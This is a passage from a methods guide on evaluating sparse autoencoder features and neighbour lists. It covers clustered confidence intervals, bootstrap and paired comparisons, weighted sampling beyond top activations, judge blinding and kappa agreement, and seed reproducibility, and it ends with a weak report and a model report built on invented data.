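If the researcher instead judges all five neighbours of every query, there are 250 judgements. Say 150 of the neighbours are relevant, which is again 60%. Putting n = 250 into the formula gives an interval of 54% to 66%, which is too narrow because the neighbours of one query are not independent. They all depend on the query's code, so if a feature for the word "doctor" dominates that code, all five may be wrong for the same reason. They also tend to resemble each other, so if one is relevant, the others are more likely to be.

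A standard correction replaces the number of judgements with an effective number:

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of queries, m the number of neighbours judged for each, and ρ the correlation between the results for two neighbours of the same query.

| ρ | Effective number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 54% to 66% |
| 0.5 | 83 | 49% to 70% |
| 1 | 50 | 46% to 72% |

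In the last case, every query has either five relevant neighbours or none, so judging the other four adds no information.

A researcher can use the bootstrap to get the interval without estimating ρ. They first compute Precision@5 for each query. They then draw 50 queries at random with replacement and average their scores, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. This method keeps the neighbours of each query together. If several queries come from the same article, the researcher should draw whole articles instead, since those queries are not independent either.

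A comparison with a baseline should use the same queries for both and compare the results query by query. If the baseline is an untrained SAE, for example, it might succeed on 22 of the 50 queries.

| | Untrained SAE succeeds | Untrained SAE fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE succeeds | 18 | 12 |
| Trained SAE fails | 4 | 16 |

Only the 16 queries on which the two SAEs differ help decide which is better. If the SAEs were equally good, each of these queries would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. A lead of 16 percentage points on 50 queries is therefore suggestive, but it could still be chance.

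### Judging examples beyond the top

Judges of a claim about a single feature often see only the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only recall. They call it recall because they treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron is active. In the earlier "medical people" example, the same quantity was called precision because the feature was the detector. It leaves out weaker activations and texts that fit the explanation but do not activate the feature.

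A later version of the work, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), describes a practical alternative. The researchers studied 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with explanations from five automatic methods, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, they estimated the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the explained concept across 50,000 images. Paying people to label every image would have cost about $600 per pair. Instead, three people rated each of 180 images, which cost $2.16 per pair and $2,160 in total.

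The saving came partly from the choice of images. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample contains few examples of them. If a concept is present in 1% of images, 180 random images will include fewer than two on average, and none at all 16% of the time. The researchers therefore gave each image a sampling probability proportional to

|a · c|

where a is the neuron's activation and c the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody knows c before the rating starts, so they estimated it with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also gave uniform sampling a weight of 20%, so that images SigLIP had misjudged still had a chance of selection.

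This over-represents some images, so the researchers corrected for it by multiplying each image's contribution by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is the probability they used. They estimate that the method needs about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone also beat uniform sampling, which is useful if no low-compute model can estimate c.

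The correlations were low, about 0.2 for the best explanation method. Two methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to those two methods' focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The study tested neurons in image models, and the researchers think such methods might do better on SAE features, which are more likely to have a single meaning. But the argument for sampling more widely applies to any feature with a label.

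An invented example with texts shows why the weights matter. A "medical people" feature is active on 1,000 texts in a corpus and inactive on 9,000. Judges read 90 random texts from each group and find medical people in 60 of the active texts and 3 of the inactive ones. Each active text in the sample represents about 11 texts in the corpus, and each inactive one represents 100. The corpus therefore contains roughly 667 relevant texts that activate the feature and 300 that don't, so the feature's recall is about 69%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 60 out of 63, or 95%.

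Even that figure is uncertain because it depends on three texts. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 90 is 1.1% to 9.3%, which means about 100 to 840 missed texts and a recall of 87% to 44%. A researcher who wants to know what a feature misses should therefore judge more of the inactive texts, or use a cheap model to find likely misses among them.

The same approach works for neighbour lists. Besides the top five, judges can read a random sample from ranks 6 to 100 and another from the rest of the pool, then weight the results by the size of each group. This can reveal relevant texts that the search ranked too low. For claims about features, judges should also read texts that activate the feature at several different strengths, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, where weaker examples often looked different from the strongest ones.

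### Blinding and agreement

Judges who know that a text came from the SAE's top five neighbours may look harder for a connection with the query. To prevent this, the researcher can mix the SAE's neighbours with those from the baselines and some random candidates, shuffle them, and show judges only the query, the candidate and the relevance rule. Similarly, the raters in *Beyond Top Activations* saw an explanation and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept, without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron.

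Blinding removes one source of error but does not make judges accurate. On images with known labels, the paid online raters were wrong about 23% of the time. With errors that frequent, even a majority vote can mislead. If a concept is present in 5% of images and raters make independent errors at the same rate on every image, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the concept is really there:

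| Votes for "present" | Raters wrong 23% of the time | Raters wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 99.7% |

Oikarinen and colleagues used the calculated probability as the label instead of a majority vote, which would count all four cases as "present". In their main analysis, the calculation started from SigLIP's estimate. This method cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together with the better choice of images, it reduced the cost by a factor of about 40.

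Most neighbour checks have no known labels from which to calculate an error rate, so the researcher has to rely on agreement between judges. Raw agreement can be misleading when relevant texts are rare. If two judges each mark 10% of candidates as relevant, they will agree on 82% of them by chance, mostly because both say "not relevant". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

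where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If these judges agree on 90% of candidates, κ is only 0.44. If each had marked half the candidates as relevant, the same raw agreement would give a κ of 0.8.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. In the main study by Oikarinen and colleagues, it was only 0.27 for one image model and 0.19 for the other. Agreement was higher on the ten neurons they used to validate the method, where the paid raters reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to poor responses and partly to poor explanations, one of which was "Undetermined Selectivity".

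A low kappa can mean that the judges were careless or that the relevance rule was vague. It helps to try the rule on a small set of practice pairs, discuss the disagreements, and revise the rule before the real judging begins. The judges should then work separately, and the report should give their agreement as measured before any discussion.

### Repeating the check with other training seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, so that only the seed differed.

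To compare them, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed.

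Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had good labels, so a feature can look convincing in one SAE and be absent from another. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its closest match in the SAE it was compared with had a similarity of only 0.10.

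In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more stability with a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The features that rarely reappeared were more often about surface form. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable features' labels.

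Repeating the training also revealed a problem that the label scores did not show. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still had features whose labels scored well, but few of those features reappeared with another seed. However, a stable feature is not necessarily conceptual, because some stable features respond to single words. A feature for the word "doctor", for example, could reappear in every SAE.

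Features also depend on how much text the SAE is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. It uses the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of matched features for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

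| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far fewer tokens, so it was little help in detecting that the features were different. In one ReLU example, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens might differ, so we would need to compare two of them to know how high the match could be. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility explicitly whenever studying individual features.

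It is less clear how much changing the seed affects neighbour lists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, as if each SAE used different axes for it. Rotating the axes does not change cosine neighbours, so the neighbour lists could be more stable than the features.

But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that stable features do not guarantee stable codes. In their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 across seeds. When two of these SAEs encoded the same activation, however, their sets of active features had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.40, which means they shared about 23 of the 40 features active in each. Another design raised the overlap to 0.63, so the instability is partly due to the architecture.

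For a claim about whole codes, the researcher should repeat the search with several SAEs that differ only in seed and report the success rate for each. It is also useful to report how many neighbours two SAEs share for the same query, because SAEs with equal success rates can return different neighbours. For a claim about a single feature, the researcher should find its closest match in each of the other SAEs and repeat the test on each match. If an SAE has no good match, the researcher should report that.

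None of these studies establishes how many seeds are enough, but three to five would at least show whether the result varies widely. A public SAE may be available from only one seed, in which case researchers should limit their claim to that SAE. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from the same seed, so comparing its layers does not show how results vary across seeds.

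### A weak report and a model report

Both reports below describe the same experiment and use invented data. For each query, the pool contains a paraphrase and, as a harder test, a sentence that uses the query's words with a different meaning.

| | Weak report | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The SAE's features capture meaning. | Whole codes from this SAE can find paraphrases that share no content words with the query. The test does not cover single features. |
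| Model and SAE | An SAE for a language model | Layer 12 of a model with 2 billion parameters, chosen on separate queries; TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 active per token |
| Pool | News sentences | 2,000 news sentences, with no exact or near copies |
| Search | Nearest neighbours | Mean of token codes, ranked by cosine similarity |
| Relevance rule | Similar meaning | The query's own paraphrase, fixed before encoding |
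| Queries | 50 sentences, of which the report prints the two best | 58 random sentences, of which 50 had a paraphrase that both judges accepted |
| Judges | Not mentioned | Two, who worked separately and saw no rankings; they agreed on 55 of the 58 paraphrases (κ = 0.74) |
| Result | 76% success | Recall@1: 38%. Recall@5, the main measure: 60% (95% interval 46% to 72%). Recall@20: 76% |
| Baselines for Recall@5 | None | Chance 0.25%, BM25 8%, untrained SAE 44%, dense activations 66% |
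| Failures at k = 5 | Not mentioned | 20 queries: in 11, the sentence with the query's words ranked above the paraphrase; in 6, other sentences on the same subject filled the list; 3 unclear |
| Training seeds | Not mentioned | Recall@5 of 50% to 62% for five trained SAEs and 38% to 46% for five untrained ones |

The 76% in the weak report is a real result, but it is Recall@20, and the report doesn't give k. The report also omits that the dense activations did at least as well as the codes, and that an untrained SAE found 44% of the paraphrases. The trained SAEs beat the untrained ones with every seed, which makes it more likely that training helped. But all ten SAEs were tested on the same 50 queries, so another set of queries could still change the size of the gap. The codes found many paraphrases but were still sensitive to wording, since more than half of the failures involved a sentence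 that repeated the query's words.
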